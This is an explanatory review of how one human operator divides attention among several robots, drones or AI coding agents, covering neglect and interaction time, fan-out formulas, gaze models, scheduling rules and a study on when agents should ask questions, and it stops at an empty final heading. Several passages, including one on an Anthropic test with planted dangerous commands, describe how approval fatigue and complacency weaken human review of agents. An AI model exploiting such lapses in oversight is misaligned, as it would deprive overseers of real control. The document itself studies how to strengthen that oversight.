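# Managing attention when one person supervises several AI or autonomous systems

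## Supervising several automated systems at once

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for automated systems, watches them and steps in when needed, but does not operate them continuously. The systems may be drones, delivery robots, driverless cars or AI agents. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out a delegated task over many steps with little input. Increasingly, one person, called the operator, supervises several systems at once, and the operator's attention then limits what the group can do.

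A software developer running four AI agents may be so busy reading one agent's bug fix that they don't notice two others have stopped, each with a question only the developer can answer. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 experienced developers in a Microsoft research organisation who work in roughly this way. Most ran two to four sessions at once. They sometimes found that an agent had been waiting for an answer, a delay one developer called "wasting my agent's time". Errors and requests for clarification needed the fastest response, but they were the signals the developers most consistently missed. Because the interviews covered only heavy users from one organisation, they illustrate the problem but can't establish how common it is.

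### The basic terms

Attention allocation refers to which system an operator serves, when, and for how long. In the example, the operator is spending all their time on the bug fix.

Interaction time is how long the operator must spend on one system at each visit. For a stopped agent, that means reading the question, thinking about it and typing a reply. Neglect time is how long a system can run alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich illustrate neglect time with a simple robot that drives in a given compass direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then waits. Its effectiveness drops to zero at the obstacle, so its neglect time is roughly the time it takes to get there. They also point out that a slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to reach the obstacle, but this is no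 improvement if the aim is to get somewhere quickly.

Switching time is the time an operator needs to choose the next system and recover an understanding of its situation. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, instead count only the choice as switching time and include the recovery in interaction time, so figures from different studies may not be directly comparable. Interaction, neglect and switching times together largely determine the fan-out, the number of systems one operator can supervise effectively at the same time.

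Situation awareness means knowing what the systems are doing, what that means and what is likely to happen next. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, takes these three levels from the psychologist Mica Endsley. Our developer would reach the first level by noticing that an agent has stopped, the second by seeing that it stopped because the instructions didn't cover failed records, and the third by realising that the agent writing the tests is about to need the same answer.

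Chen and colleagues describe Thomas Sheridan's account of the supervisor's job as a cycle of planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. They note that how much the supervisor needs to monitor and intervene depends on how well they planned and instructed. Some attention problems therefore begin before any system starts running.

### Why attention runs short

People can do some things at once, but they mostly can't make two decisions at once. In a standard laboratory test, a person hears a tone, sees a digit a fraction of a second later and has to classify both by pressing keys. The closer together the two arrive, the slower the response to the digit. The theory that this delay comes from a bottleneck where the brain selects a response is still widely accepted, according to the review *Efficient multitasking*. On this theory, seeing the digit and moving a finger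 can overlap with the first task, but the second decision has to wait for the first. *Is multitasking efficient?* (Jung, Janczyk and colleagues, 2026) mentions a rival account, in which people could make the decisions in parallel but choose to take them in turn. Which account is right makes little practical difference to someone with two agents waiting. The laboratory results can't show how large the problem is for that person, since classifying a tone takes about a second and judging an agent's design proposal may take ten minutes.

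Switching between systems also slows the supervisor down. Chen and colleagues cite a 2006 experiment by Squire and colleagues, using a simulated robot game, in which switching tasks slowed responses by several seconds, especially when automation was involved. According to the National Research Council's *Attention and Multitasking* (1998), this slowdown often persists after some practice when the tasks differ substantially.

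Memory also suffers when people switch between systems. One developer told Long and colleagues about returning to a window and being unable to remember, or even find, the instructions given there. Laboratory evidence is mixed. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* found that an interruption slowed people's first step after returning to the task but did not increase errors, whereas some earlier studies found more errors. The earlier studies used longer sequences of steps, which make it harder to keep one's place. An hour-long coding session probably resembles those longer sequences more than it does a task of three or four steps.

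According to the National Research Council, people whose load becomes too great may keep doing everything but less well, attend to fewer things, put tasks in a queue, or drop everything and walk away. Shedding or delaying tasks can be sensible if the operator picks the right ones, and much of the research on attention concerns that choice.

Operators also miss rare faults, even when the evidence is on the screen. Chen and colleagues cite a 2002 aviation study in which pilots detected only about 30% of the changes that should have led them to revise a flight plan. They also cite a 2001 aviation study in which pilots caught one of 32 unexpected mode changes in an automated aid. The automation was much simpler than today's AI agents, so these numbers are evidence about human monitoring rather than any current product.

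Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a recent parallel involving Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask permission before it runs a command. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers, and partway through each session the study replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic used the result to support replacing the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, and developers guarding their own code might do better. Still, anyone reading carefully should have refused these commands. Researchers define complacency as checking an automated system less often than its actual reliability warrants.

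### Methods for directing attention

Attention management is any deliberate method of improving how a supervisor allocates attention, whether through the interface, automation, training or staffing. Foster (2026) argues in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that continuously running AI agents make such methods a central part of oversight, because a person might supervise one agent in detail but with hundreds must choose which ones to scrutinize.

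*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three approaches to directing an operator's attention among robots. A display can show each robot's status and plans, a warning can mark a critical event, or software can suggest or dictate which robot the operator should attend to next. Designers and employers can also change when messages arrive, how well operators divide their time, and how much work each person receives.

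| Method | What it changes | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Showing status | One view holds the state, plans and progress of every system | The operator loses track of what each system is doing |
| Alerting | A sound, colour or vibration marks an event that may need a response | A stopped or failing system escapes notice |
| Recommending or choosing the next system | Software ranks the systems or selects one | The operator serves a less urgent system first |
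| Timing interruptions | Software holds a message until a better moment | A question arrives mid-task and slows the return to it |
| Training | Operators practise dividing their time across systems | The operator fixes on one system or checks in a poor order |
| Moving tasks to or from automation | Automation takes over work or hands it back | The operator has too much to do, or so little that vigilance lapses |
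| Changing staffing | The employer changes the number of systems per person or adds help | More requests arrive than one person can handle |

The methods can interfere with each other. An alert that gets a stopped agent restarted also interrupts the operator's other work, and the time lost depends on when the alert arrives. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, people working through a short sequence of steps lost between 485 and 639 milliseconds when they returned to it, depending on where in the sequence they were interrupted. These losses are small, but they were measured on a small task.

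Crandall and colleagues note that people are often poor schedulers, particularly under time pressure, which is a reason to let software recommend what the operator should attend to next. But if the software's model of the situation is inaccurate, its recommendations can lower performance and add to the operator's work.

Adaptive automation takes over tasks or hands them back during the work, depending on the operator's workload, performance or state.

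### Consent and exception

When automation can act on its own proposals, its designer must decide whether it should act if the operator doesn't respond. Under management by consent, the automation acts only if the operator approves its proposal. A coding agent that displays a command and waits for permission to run it works this way. Under management by exception, the automation acts unless the operator objects. Chen and colleagues describe a 2004 drone simulation by Ruff and colleagues in which the automation proposed a new route and adopted it after a set time unless the operator overruled it.

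Requiring the operator's consent takes some attention for every action, and it protects against mistakes only if the operator reads the request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users aren't reading the requests. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read some requests more carefully than others, although people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

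Management by exception, in which a system acts unless the supervisor vetoes it, saves the effort of approving each action. But it makes inattention more dangerous, because a proposal that nobody notices goes ahead. In a 1998 survey of airline pilots by Olson and Sarter, summarised by Chen and colleagues, most pilots preferred management by consent, in which the system waits for approval, in normal conditions. They preferred exception under time pressure and high workload, or when the task was very complex or not critical. The preference for exception under time pressure is somewhat troubling, because a pilot short of time is also badly placed to spot an action that needs a veto.

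The phrase "manage by exception" has a looser meaning in remote robot operation. *Attune* (2026) contrasts operators who watch camera feeds continuously with those who manage by exception, meaning that they respond to alerts.

### How studies measure success

The most direct measure is a mission score, which rates how well the person and the systems did the job together. In an experiment that Crandall and colleagues analysed, each operator had eight minutes to send simulated robots into a maze-like building and bring out up to 22 tokens. The score was the number of tokens collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end. On average, operators brought out the most tokens when they had about six robots, but the more robots they supervised, the more they left behind. Scores were highest with four to six robots. That range depends on counting a lost robot as equal to one token, and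 an operator with expensive robots would want a larger penalty for each loss.

Other studies plant events, such as a fault or a dangerous command, and count how many the operator misses. A fair count also includes needless interventions, because an operator could avoid missing any event by stopping everything.

Overlapping two tasks can increase the sum of their response times while reducing the total elapsed time. Jung and colleagues give an example with two tasks that take 500 milliseconds each. If the second task appears as soon as the person finishes the first, both the sum and the elapsed time are 1,000 milliseconds. If the second task instead appears 50 milliseconds after the first, and the bottleneck delays the second response by 200 milliseconds, the response times are 500 and 700 milliseconds. Their sum rises to 1,200 milliseconds, but the person finishes both tasks after 50 + 700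 = 750 milliseconds. In supervisory control, the sum corresponds to how long the systems waited in total, and the elapsed time to how soon the operator had dealt with all of them. Either could be the right measure, depending on what harm waiting does.

Greater speed may also bring more errors, effort or stress, which is one reason to measure workload separately. Crandall and Cummings list three ways to measure it: asking operators to rate it, recording physiological signs, or giving operators a secondary task to see how much capacity they have left. As an example of a secondary task, Olsen and Goodrich imagine an operator who guides a robot past some trees while counting the birds nesting in them. If a new interface lets the operator find more birds without slowing the robot down, the robot needs less attention.

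Workload and performance don't always improve together. Chen and colleagues report that in a 2002 drone simulation by Ruff and colleagues, management by exception lowered workload ratings but also worsened performance, as operators settled for results that were good enough. Under management by consent, operators who had reason to doubt the automation put extra effort into checking it. A low workload rating can therefore reflect either a better tool or an operator who has stopped checking.

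Situation awareness is hard to measure because asking operators what they know interrupts their work. In 2007, Crandall and Cummings wrote that it was an open question how to measure this awareness objectively and without intrusion.

Eye tracking avoids the interruption. The usual measure is percent dwell time, the share of time that the eyes rest on a given part of the display. It leaves out the order of looking, so Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, add two measures of randomness. Stationary gaze entropy describes how widely a person's looks spread over the display:

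H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of looking at area i. The value is zero if the person looks at only one area and highest if they look at all areas equally. Gaze transition entropy applies the same idea to moves between areas, measuring how hard it is to predict the next look from the current one. Someone who checks three screens in a fixed rotation spreads their looks evenly, but their transition entropy is zero because each move is predictable.

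Cui and colleagues measured stationary and transition entropy in students who steered a moving target with a joystick, monitored gauges with an imperfect automated aid, and answered radio messages. When the steering became harder, stationary entropy fell from 0.72 to 0.58, meaning that people looked around less, and transition entropy fell from 0.23 to 0.19, meaning that they did so more predictably. More frequent radio messages raised both measures. Neither a rise nor a fall is good in itself. People who scan more narrowly may be concentrating sensibly or neglecting the gauges, and a record of missed faults is needed to tell which.

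Many of these experiments use a within-subjects design, in which each person works under every condition, so that differences in skill between people do not distort the comparison. Long and colleagues tested a planning and monitoring tool this way, with 16 developers who each worked both with and without it. The developers completed short coding tasks at a 63% higher rate with the tool, but their sense of control over the agents did not change significantly. Researchers call a difference statistically significant when a difference at least that large would be unlikely, conventionally less than a 5% chance, if the conditions really had the same effect. With only 16 people, the study could easily have missed a modest change in sense of control.

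## Models of how many systems one person can supervise and which to serve first

Suppose a delivery robot runs acceptably for 60 seconds after each visit from its operator, and each visit takes 20 seconds. While the robot runs alone, the operator has time for three more visits and can spend them on three other robots, which makes four robots in all. If NT stands for neglect time and IT for interaction time, the fan-out is:

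FO = NT / IT + 1

The ratio of neglect time to interaction time is the number of other robots a person can attend to while one robot runs unattended, and the 1 adds that robot to the total. Doubling the neglect time to 120 seconds or halving the interaction time to 10 seconds raises the fan-out from four to seven. A faster interface can therefore increase the fan-out as much as a more independent robot.

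### What waiting does to capacity

Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, credit this formula to Olsen and Wood (2003) and point out that it describes a perfect operator. It assumes that requests never overlap, that the operator never sits idle while a robot needs help, and that the operator always picks the right robot. In the example, four visits of 20 seconds fill the whole 80-second cycle, so the operator is busy 100% of the time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. A 70% ceiling leaves 56 seconds per cycle, enough for 2.8 robots rather than four.

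Cummings and Mitchell extended the formula to cover waiting. A robot may wait in a queue because the operator is busy with another one. It may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help, which they call a loss of situation awareness. They count the time the operator spends working out and sending a solution as part of the interaction. If WT stands for the other waits, the formula becomes:

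FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each robot in the example waits 20 seconds before each visit, the fan-out falls from 4 to 60/40 + 1 = 2.5.

This formula follows exactly from the original reasoning when the operator does nothing useful during the wait, because each visit then takes 40 seconds of the operator's time instead of 20. It fits queues less well because the operator is serving another robot while one waits. Adding the queueing time to the denominator then works more like a penalty for letting robots wait. Cummings and Mitchell describe the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a particular person could handle.

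The waits were measured in an experiment in which 12 people each supervised four simulated drones on a bombing mission. The drones flew themselves, and the operators revised plans when something unexpected happened. Each person worked through one 30-minute session with 7 such events and another with 13. Three people had a text table of the schedule, three had a graphical timeline, and three had a timeline that also highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes. The last three had management by exception, in which the automation armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

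Waits caused by lost situation awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured waits into the formula for the harder session, the predicted capacity dropped by 36% to 67%, depending on the decision aid. The drop was 36% even with management by exception, which should have removed most of the queueing.

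The recommendations did surprisingly badly. Operators who had them became absorbed in removing the busy periods that the software predicted and missed drones that needed help. The software addressed one conflict at a time, and its suggestions sometimes created new conflicts later in the schedule. Only three people used each aid, so the differences between aids are weak evidence. The simulation also ran several times faster than a real mission and used much simpler automation than today's. I would put more weight on the finding that unnoticed problems mattered more than queues, since it held in both sessions and didn't differ significantly between aids.

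Nehme and Cummings built the same waits into a discrete-event simulation, which jumps from one event to the next and tracks which vehicles are waiting. One simulated operator serves a queue of vehicles, each with its own neglect time and interaction time. The operator can visit vehicles as often as needed or more often, and can serve them in order of arrival or by priority. The simulation adds time when the operator switches to a different type of vehicle or task. It also adds a delay for lost situation awareness of up to a quarter of a vehicle's neglect time, which is greatest when the operator is either very busy or nearly idle.

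A simple calculation from their inputs, ignoring all waiting, shows how the mix of vehicles affects the operator's workload. Three drones that each need a 10-second visit after 60 seconds alone keep the operator busy about 43% of the time. Replacing one with a surface vessel that needs a visit after 30 seconds raises this to 54%. Replacing it with a communications drone that can run for 120 seconds lowers it to 36%. An operator who checks each of the original three drones after 30 seconds instead of 60 is busy 75% of the time, so micromanaging can take up more of the operator's time than swapping in a more demanding vehicle.

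Across the simulated teams and visiting habits, performance fell as the operator got busier, with a correlation of −0.90. Part of this relationship follows from Nehme and Cummings's assumption that a very busy operator notices problems late. Simulations like theirs are an inexpensive way to compare staffing plans, but only experiments with people can establish how quickly awareness declines as operators get busier.

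### Where people look

Since unnoticed problems cost so much, it helps to know what draws an operator's eyes. Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed the SEEV model for this purpose in 2001. The letters stand for salience, effort, expectancy and value. One version gives each area of a display a score:

score = s·S − f·F + e·E·V

S is how much the area stands out, F is the effort of moving the eyes or head to it, E is how often the person expects something new there, and V is how much the information matters. The lowercase letters are weights. A developer would look at an agent window that flashes, sits on the main screen, changes often and concerns the live database.

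If the operator expects nothing to happen in an area, the product of expectancy and value is close to zero, however much the area matters. An important but very reliable system will therefore get few looks unless the fault itself is conspicuous.

The model predicted fairly well how pilots would divide their attention in a realistic simulator of a Boeing 747 cockpit. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with what the pilots did, according to Wickens, Sebok and colleagues. This correlation mostly reflects routine scanning, so the model could still be wrong about rare emergencies.

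Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, tested an extended model on those emergencies. They pooled results from 25 flight-simulator studies in which something unexpected happened, such as another aircraft entering the runway. Pilots missed 48% of the events that came as a complete surprise and 29% of those that followed an earlier failure. The model's predicted miss rates correlated with the observed rates at 0.73 and fell within 14 percentage points of them in all six conditions they compared.

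Surprise made a difference only for events outside the window, where pilots missed 50% of complete surprises and 23% of later events. On the instruments, they missed 41% of both. Wickens and colleagues warn that many of the studies with surprises outside the window used a compelling navigation display inside the cockpit, which may have drawn the pilots' eyes down. Expectancy therefore probably matters, but these numbers may exaggerate its effect.

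Related models cover which task people choose as well as where they look. Cui and colleagues describe the Strategic Task Overload Model, in which the chance of switching to a task depends on its priority, difficulty, salience and interest. SEEV has no counterpart to interest, which seems important for people who supervise AI agents. A developer may well turn to the agent with the most interesting bug while a dull but urgent question from another agent waits.

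Bao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Supervisors' Visual Attention Allocation Modeling Using Hybrid Entropy*, tried to predict attention from importance alone. They give each part of a display an importance V between 0 and 1. Their formula combines people's tendency to attend more to what matters, represented by −ln(1 − V), with their tendency to attend more to what is uncertain, represented by a factor that peaks at V = 0.5. For two fans with importance 0.9 and 0.5, the formula predicts that the more important fan gets about 2.3 times as much attention.

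Bao and colleagues tested the formula with fourteen students, who watched the speeds of four simulated subway fans for five minutes and pressed a key when one ran too fast. They report good agreement with the formula. But they told the students how important each fan was and awarded points accordingly, so the test shows that people can follow stated priorities in a short task, while operators in most workplaces have to work out the priorities themselves.

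### Where people should look

A model that perfectly predicts what people attend to would also reproduce their mistakes. To work out what they should attend to, a modeler must specify how valuable the work is and how much harm delay does.

In the late 1970s, Sheridan and Tulga used a simple computer game to study how people divide their attention among tasks, with aircraft pilots in mind (*A Model for Dynamic Allocation of Human Attention Among Multiple Tasks*). Each task was a block that moved across a screen towards a deadline. The block's height showed how much the task was worth per unit of work, and its width showed how much work remained. The player worked on one block at a time and lost whatever was unfinished when a block reached the deadline.

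Their model uses dynamic programming, a method that finds the best sequence of decisions by working out the value of every situation that could follow. The model computes the best order for all the blocks on the screen, takes the first step, and recomputes the order when a new block appears. A reaction delay and a discount that gives less weight to later rewards are two settings that make the model more like a person. A third setting, which favoured blocks close to their deadline, explained little.

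Planning the whole sequence without any discount was best when all the blocks were there from the start, but a slight discount sometimes did better when new blocks kept arriving. Suppose an unimportant task is about to expire and an important one can wait. A planner who sees only these two will do the unimportant task first, because there is time for both. If another important task then appears, there may no longer be time for both important ones. Sheridan and Tulga conclude that someone with a lot to do and new tasks constantly arriving should mostly do the most important thing first and not plan too far ahead.

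The three players earned 93% of the available value under the standard conditions, 80% when tasks arrived faster, and 65% when Sheridan and Tulga halved the players' working speed, though even the best schedule would have lost some value at that speed. So people can be good schedulers when a screen shows them the worth, length and deadline of every task. Operators of real systems rarely have that information, and experiments with human operators, such as the one Crandall and colleagues ran, are needed to test whether a computed schedule helps them.

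Scheduling is much simpler when every task is already waiting and the operator must serve them all. Smith's rule, from 1956, then gives the order with the lowest total penalty for delay. The operator divides each task's penalty per minute by the number of minutes it takes to serve, and starts with the highest result. For example, if agent A's question carries a penalty of 4 for each minute until it is answered and takes 10 minutes to answer, while B's carries a penalty of 1 and takes 2 minutes, the ratios are 0.4 and 0.5, so B goes first. The total penalty is 2 + 48 = 50, compared with 40 + 12 = 52 if A goes first. If all the questions take equally long, the rule reduces to serving the most urgent one first.

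Robots complicate the choice of which system to serve first because their condition keeps changing while they wait. A robot that is running well may fail, so an operator may want to help it through a difficult stretch before it gets stuck. Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, model a fleet of delivery robots moving through a series of waypoints. At each waypoint a robot is either working or stuck, and a stuck robot stays stuck until an operator takes over. The probabilities of progress and failure depend on whether an operator is helping.

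Computing the exact solution quickly becomes impractical as the fleet grows. A robot with 10 waypoints has 21 possible states, counting arrival, so 10 such robots have 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, joint states. Dahiya and colleagues therefore treat the fleet as a restless bandit, a mathematical problem in which someone must divide limited attention among several processes that all keep changing. The usual shortcut is the Whittle index, which is based on a hypothetical fee for each period of help. A robot's index is the fee at which helping it stops being worthwhile, and the operators help the robots with the highest indices.

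The index makes sense only if a robot that isn't worth helping at one fee is never worth helping at a higher one. Dahiya and colleagues derive conditions for checking this separately for each robot, so the work grows in proportion to the number of robots. In their simulations, the index policy came close to the best possible result and beat several simpler policies, including ones that looked one or two steps ahead. However, the index doesn't guarantee the best result, and it scores each robot without considering what the others need.

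### When an AI agent should search, work or ask

An AI agent can often find a missing fact itself instead of asking the person supervising it, so the number of requests is partly a matter of choice. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study this choice when several agents share one person. In their running example, a procurement manager has several agents, each handling a purchase. An agent needs to know the longest acceptable delivery time, which the manager may have stated in an earlier order.

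In each period, an agent can search the records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing fact, or wait. It can also send the manager a question. The manager is available in each period with probability a and answers at most one question per period. While a question is waiting, the agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer. A central controller makes all these decisions to keep the total cost low. The total includes a cost for every period a task remains unfinished and for each search, interruption and answer.

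Let p be the probability that the fact is in the records and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the probability that the next search succeeds is:

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / [1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ]

The numerator is the probability that the fact is there, k searches missed it and the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that k searches fail, either because the fact isn't there or because they missed it. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 0.30 chance of success. After one failure the chance is 0.15/0.70 = 0.21, and after two it is 0.075/0.55 = 0.14. The chance falls because each failure makes it more likely that the fact isn't there.

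For a single agent with no other work left, the best policy is to search up to a certain number of failures and then ask. Once it has asked, it should search again while the person is unavailable only if

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

where η is the cost of an answer, w the cost of each period of delay and c the cost of a search. A successful search saves the answer and an average wait of 1/a periods. With η = w = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, and the same p and α as before, the agent should keep looking until five searches have failed. When it should first ask depends on the cost of interrupting. If an interruption costs 1.5 or less, it should ask at once, and if it costs 8, it should ask after three failures.

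Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with other work to do can be in more of a hurry to ask the person a question than an agent with none. An agent with nothing else to do loses little by searching before it asks. A busy agent would have to put its work aside to search, but it can keep working while its question waits. In one of their examples, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when the agent is given one extra unit of work.

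Letting agents withdraw questions can have a similar effect. In another example, it raises the chance of a human answer from 50% to 75% and lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55, because the task finishes sooner. A company that judged its agents by how rarely they ask would therefore sometimes reward the worse policy. The reduction is small, and it depends on the costs that Wang and colleagues assign to interruptions and answers.

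### Why a ranking of agents isn't enough

Wang and colleagues prove that, with several agents, no score based only on a waiting question's own task always ranks the questions in the best order. Their example has three tasks, each missing a fact. Delaying task A carries a penalty of 4 per period, and its missing fact is in the records with probability 0.75. For task B, the penalty is 1 per period and the probability is 0.10. For task C, the penalty is 0.5 per period, and only the person can supply the fact. The person is always available, one search settles whether a fact is in the records, and searches and questions carry very small penalties.

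| Waiting tasks | Cost if A goes first | Cost if B goes first | Cost if C goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | not applicable |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B waiting, the person should answer A's urgent question while B searches. B will probably fail and need an answer in the next period, but the delay does little harm. When C joins, this plan probably leaves both B and C in the queue. The person should then answer B while A searches, because A has a 75% chance of finding its fact, which would leave the person free to answer C. A and B are the same in both cases, so no score based on each task alone could lead to the right choice in both.

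Reversals like this seem to be rare. Wang and colleagues drew random sets of three tasks and kept 3,942 in which one of the first two tasks clearly should go before the other. Adding the third task reversed that order in 2.0% of them and changed the best first decision in 0.8%. A simple ranking may therefore be good enough for many small sets of tasks, even though it can't be optimal in general.

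### Putting a price on shared attention

The authors' own method, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, takes account of the other tasks without solving the whole problem. It first works out the lowest expected cost of each task if that task had a person to itself. It then works out the cost of each pair of tasks sharing one person. The difference is the price of sharing:

Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ

Here Vᵢ and Vⱼ are the losses on the two tasks when each has its own person, and Vᵢⱼ is their combined loss when they share one. Suppose two agents have no other work to do and can't answer their own questions. Each period of delay loses 4 for the first agent and 1 for the second, and the person is available half the time. The person should answer the first agent first, which makes the second wait two extra periods on average, so sharing the person adds a loss of 1 × 2 = 2.

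The policy estimates the future cost of any situation by adding the costs of the single tasks and the prices of all the pairs. In each period, it chooses the plan with the lowest sum of immediate cost and estimated future cost. The estimate is exact when at most two questions remain unresolved. In the example with A, B and C, answering either A or B leaves at most two, so the policy compares these choices correctly and picks B. Wang and colleagues prove that when no search can succeed any more, the policy's cost is at most twice the optimum.

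It usually does far better than that. They tested it on 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, which were small enough for them to compute the best possible policy. The Pairwise Coordination Policy cost 0.07% more than the optimum on average and 1.87% more in the worst case. It also cost less on average than three standard rules:

- 18% less than always asking the most urgent question and never searching
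- 29% less than finishing all other work, searching once and then asking
- 31% less than asking in random order and never searching

Most of this advantage comes from weighing searching against asking for each task, not from the pairwise prices. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that does this weighing but ignores the competition for the person. It came within 1.24% of the optimum, and adding the prices saved only another 1.1% on average. The prices matter more as the number of tasks grows. In simulations with 48 tasks, they saved 12.1%, mainly because agents searched more and left the person free for others. For someone with three or four agents, getting each agent to search sensibly before asking would probably bring most of the benefit.

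Wang and colleagues then had AI agents carry out the procurement tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol model. Each agent had to pick the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver in time, and its search results included outdated and unapproved documents as decoys. They ran ten sets of four tasks in each of four settings, with these average costs:

| Person available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Same policy without prices | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
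|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every period | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Every period | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of periods | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of periods | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

The prices made a clear difference only when the person was seldom available and the penalty for searching was high. Agents deciding separately would then all queue, because none would judge a search worthwhile. The pairwise policy had some of them search anyway, because a success would also shorten the queue for the others. The average saving was 11.2%, but it varied so much between sets of tasks (a standard deviation of 27.2%) that ten sets are too few to estimate it precisely. The mathematical model predicts a similar saving of 9.4%, which makes the result more believable.

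The "person" in this case study was a script that always returned the right answer. The agents also completed every step of all 640 supplier choices correctly and were never misled by a decoy. The study therefore shows that the policy can coordinate real AI agents, but it provides no evidence about human attention.

### How well the assumptions hold

All these policies rely on estimated probabilities. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of wrong estimates on 144 of their four-task cases. Errors such as halving the estimated chance that a fact is in the records raised the average gap to the optimum from 0.10% to at most 0.74%. The worst single case, 10.3% above the optimum, occurred when the policy underestimated how often the person was available. Under that error, the version without prices did better on average, so a team that can't estimate its operator's availability might do better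 with that simpler version.

People can't easily fill this gap with their own judgement. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell) analyses a 12-person experiment with the same drone simulation. Operators tended to treat all probabilities alike unless the display showed the uncertainty. One such probability, the chance of getting a deadline moved, depended heavily on how early they asked. This supports letting software handle the probabilities, provided it has records to estimate them from.

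The assumption that every human answer is correct looks weaker. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people describing their use of AI said that under time pressure they prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the AI produced its output. They also checked less when they had little interest in the task or more confidence in the AI. An operator with a long queue faces the same kind of time pressure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research on anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. An agent that attaches a suggested answer to its question will probably get a faster reply, but that reply may be less reliable.

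If answers can be wrong, the fastest way through the queue may not be the best. A wrong delivery limit could lead an agent to order from the wrong supplier, and correcting that could be far worse than a few periods of delay. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents may also act on a guess or an outdated record and have to redo the work, but they leave both possibilities out of the model.

The model also leaves out switching time. An answer takes one period whether the person has just dealt with a similar question or has to reconstruct an hour of unfamiliar work. Cummings and Mitchell think this reorientation takes real time, but they couldn't measure it, because mouse clicks showed when an operator turned to a drone but not when the operator understood its situation. If switching time were included, the best order would depend on what the operator had just been doing. For example, if two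 agents are working on the same program, it may be better to answer both before turning to a more urgent question elsewhere. Wang and colleagues also note that people often check in for a while and answer several questions together, which their model rules out.

The simulated person also never gets tired, so the fiftieth answer takes no more effort than the first and is just as good. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated approval requests wear down scrutiny until review becomes a reflex, and that this can happen unnoticed long before anything fails. Consistent with this, paid testers in an Anthropic study refused dangerous commands less often as a session went on. If each question makes later answers a little worse, asking has a downside that the model leaves out, and the result that good agents should sometimes ask more would hold in fewer cases.

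Finally, the models treat the systems' needs as independent. Dahiya and colleagues assume that one robot's failures have no bearing on another's, and Wang and colleagues assume that whether one missing fact is in the records has no bearing on whether another is. In practice, one cause can affect many systems at once. A power cut can leave a whole fleet of driverless cars requesting help, and one ambiguous instruction can stop every agent that received it.

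How long questions wait depends on when they arrive as well as on the operator's average workload. Suppose four agents each ask one question an hour, and each answer takes five minutes. The operator is busy for 20 minutes of the hour, which is well below the 70% ceiling. If the questions arrive 15 minutes apart, none of them waits, but if they all arrive together, they wait 0, 5, 10 and 15 minutes, or 7.5 minutes on average. If the four questions share a cause, one answer may settle them all, and a controller that detected this could send the operator a single question.

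## Experiments on telling the operator which system needs attention next

In 2011, Crandall and colleagues tested whether operators do better with a computed service order than with their own judgement. They ran two experiments on simulated search-and-rescue robots, which were much simpler than today's autonomous systems. In the first, they recorded how people divided their attention without guidance. They used those records to compute a better order, which they gave to new operators in the second experiment.

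### How people chose without guidance

Both experiments used the eight-minute game in which robots fetch tokens from a maze-like building. The operator gives a robot a destination, changes its route if necessary and helps it pick up the token. Each pickup requires the operator to find a named city on a map of the United States, which simulates examining camera images. A yellow message appears when a robot has no destination, needs help with a pickup or risks being left inside when the game ends.

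Sixteen people each played with two, four, six and eight robots. Scores were highest with four to six robots and fell with eight, although an operator could have done as well as with six by leaving two outside. Only three of the 16 left surplus robots idle. Most sent in more robots than they could serve and spent the last minute calling some of them back without tokens, often too late. So part of the apparent limit on fan-out came from how operators misallocated their attention, which guidance might correct.

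### Computing a better order

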